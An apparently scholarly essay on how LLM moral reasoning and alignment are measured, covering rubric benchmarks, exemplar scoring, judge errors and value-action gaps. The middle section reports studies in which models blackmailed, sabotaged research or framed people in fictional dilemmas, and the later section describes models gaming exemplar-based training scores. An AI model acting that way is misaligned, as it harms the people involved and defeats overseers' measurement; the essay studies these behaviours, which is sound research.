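Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute many of the marks that models lost on *MoReBench* to its rubrics. The benchmark's instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 of the criteria and, with a second model, rewrote the 44% that seemed too specific. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

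Their complaint is reasonable, since a criterion that requires Ana's friend to give his own opinion would be unfair in the same way. But easier criteria raise scores whether or not the old ones were unfair. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A test that barely separates these two probably misses much of what makes moral advice good.

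Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics. On 100 dilemmas, Mistral 7B's rubrics covered 86% of what the experts' rubrics contained, but its answers scored only 54 out of 100 on the experts' rubrics. A model can therefore list the right considerations when asked and still leave many of them out of its advice. The models also proposed many considerations that the experts had missed. An answer gets no credit under the experts' rubric for raising one of these, just as a sound answer gets a low score if it resembles no exemplar.

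### Whether the model responds to what matters

A model's written reasoning may itself be imitation. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, discuss this problem in a 2026 *Nature* paper on testing moral competence (giving acceptable answers for the right reasons). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the three problems they raise. A model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning. Moral questions involve many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without consistently holding any of them.

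UAB Reporter (2026) describes proposed tests that use unfamiliar questions and then change one detail at a time. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if it keeps a surprise party secret. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added, but not when the day changes from Monday to Tuesday. These tests don't require an exemplar or the model's own account of its reasons, but someone must decide which details are morally relevant.

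Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that many tests present the model with the relevant features already identified. They score five abilities separately, including noticing that important information is missing. Distance to an exemplar measures this ability badly. If the exemplars all answer the question, a reply that asks Ana's friend whether she has another source of income will be far from them, even if it is the most sensible first reply.

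### Teaching with examples and with explanations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared ways to stop a model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so 22% of the time.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits.

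A much smaller set of examples worked better. In these, the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The rate on the test fell to about 1%, and the model also did better than the others in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about that statement and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

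These experiments suggest that examples teach more when they include reasons, and that a model can learn to pass a test without improving much elsewhere. They don't show that examples are a poor way to teach, because the advice set itself consisted of good answers. They also don't show that exemplars are a poor way to measure alignment, because nobody scored an answer by its distance from an exemplar. Exemplars that teach poorly could still be useful for scoring answers.

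A high score for closeness to the exemplars is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations if its developer trained it on cases like those in the test. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could receive identical training on how to behave and still adopt different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents explaining those values. Two such models might match the same exemplars on familiar questions and give very different advice on new ones.

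Similar wording is also a poor guide to how training a model on one value affects its other values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training models on one value at a time. The textual similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted the effect (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity in the models' internal activity predicted it much better (0.45). Embeddings of example answers also predicted it better than embeddings of descriptions, which is a point in favor of exemplars over stated principles.

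### When closeness becomes the target

A developer can use closeness to exemplars to train a model as well as test it. The model doesn't see the exemplars, so it can't copy them, but it can learn phrases that many of them share.

Suppose most exemplars open with a sympathetic sentence, and an answer scores 0.5 plus 0.1 for such an opening and 0.05 for sound advice. If each feature appears in half of the model's answers, independently of the other, the average score is 0.575. Training that rewards above-average answers then makes unsound advice with a sympathetic opening, which scores 0.60, more common and sound advice without one, which scores 0.55, less common.

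Once every answer has the opening, the answers differ only in soundness, and training starts to reward soundness. But exemplars are also alike in length, tone and layout, and the model may spend a long time learning those first. A score that agreed well with people's judgments before training may agree much less afterward, because training has selected answers that the score overrates. The BLEU-trained model in BLEUBERI did nearly as well as one trained with a reward model, so this is not inevitable, but the risk is a reason to test a trained model with a different measure from the one used to train it.

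Rubrics have the same weakness. A model that learns to mention every likely consideration will meet more criteria, even if it never identifies which consideration should decide the matter.

### The case against marking reasons

A criterion such as "recommends honesty" is a small principle, so the particularist can object that honesty sometimes counts against an answer. This is a serious problem for a rubric that applies to every question. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. A rubric for a single case is easier to defend, because even Dancy could agree that the danger to the brother's sister matters in that case.

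A separate rubric that gives persuasiveness a fixed weight will still rank persuasive bad advice above clumsy bad advice, as a distance score does. An evaluator could instead let the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. In Gunjal and colleagues' work, this did better overall than adding up the weights, but how the judge reached its rating is harder to see.

Judges also make mistakes. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) used a judge to check whether models keep the same opinion when a question's wording favors the opposite side. People scored pairs of answers written to be consistent at 99 out of 100 on average, while the judge scored them at 82.

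The models' results also raise doubt about whether stated reasons reflect a model's view. In one pair of prompts, the model is asked to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers and, separately, why it believes they are beneficial. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 69 for consistency across such pairs, and GPT-5's chat version scored 19. Both of a model's arguments might score well on a rubric, although they can't both express its view. The consistency scores may exaggerate the problem, however, because the prompts specify which side to argue, and a model that refuses both times counts as perfectly consistent.

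A model's actions can also differ from its stated values. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with 56 values in settings covering 12 countries and 11 topics. They then had each model choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o-mini's statement and action disagreed in 15% of cases. The paper's main measure gives the same model 0.56 out of 1, which makes the gap look larger because the measure leaves out the many cases where the model both endorsed a value and acted on it.

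In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether models follow their values more closely when they reason before giving advice. Each model selected which of ten values the advice should encourage, then gave the advice either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. On 500 requests, reasoning first lowered the match between selected values and advice for three of the four models. GPT-4o's match fell from 0.45 to 0.42, where guessing would give about 0.30. Only Gemini 3 Flash improved, from 0.48 to 0.50.

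These differences are small, and some of the mismatches may be harmless. If a model said that the advice should encourage tradition and then gave advice that didn't mention it, the researchers counted a mismatch, even if nothing in the advice went against tradition. Answer length may also matter. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) found only a weak correlation between the values models showed in short and long answers, though it mostly tested small models.

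An evaluator who grades a model's reasons still has to check its advice. A chatbot could explain at length why a threatened woman's safety matters more than her brother's curiosity, and then tell him where she is. Rakshit and colleagues found that correcting a model's final answer aligned it with a set of values more reliably than correcting its reasoning.
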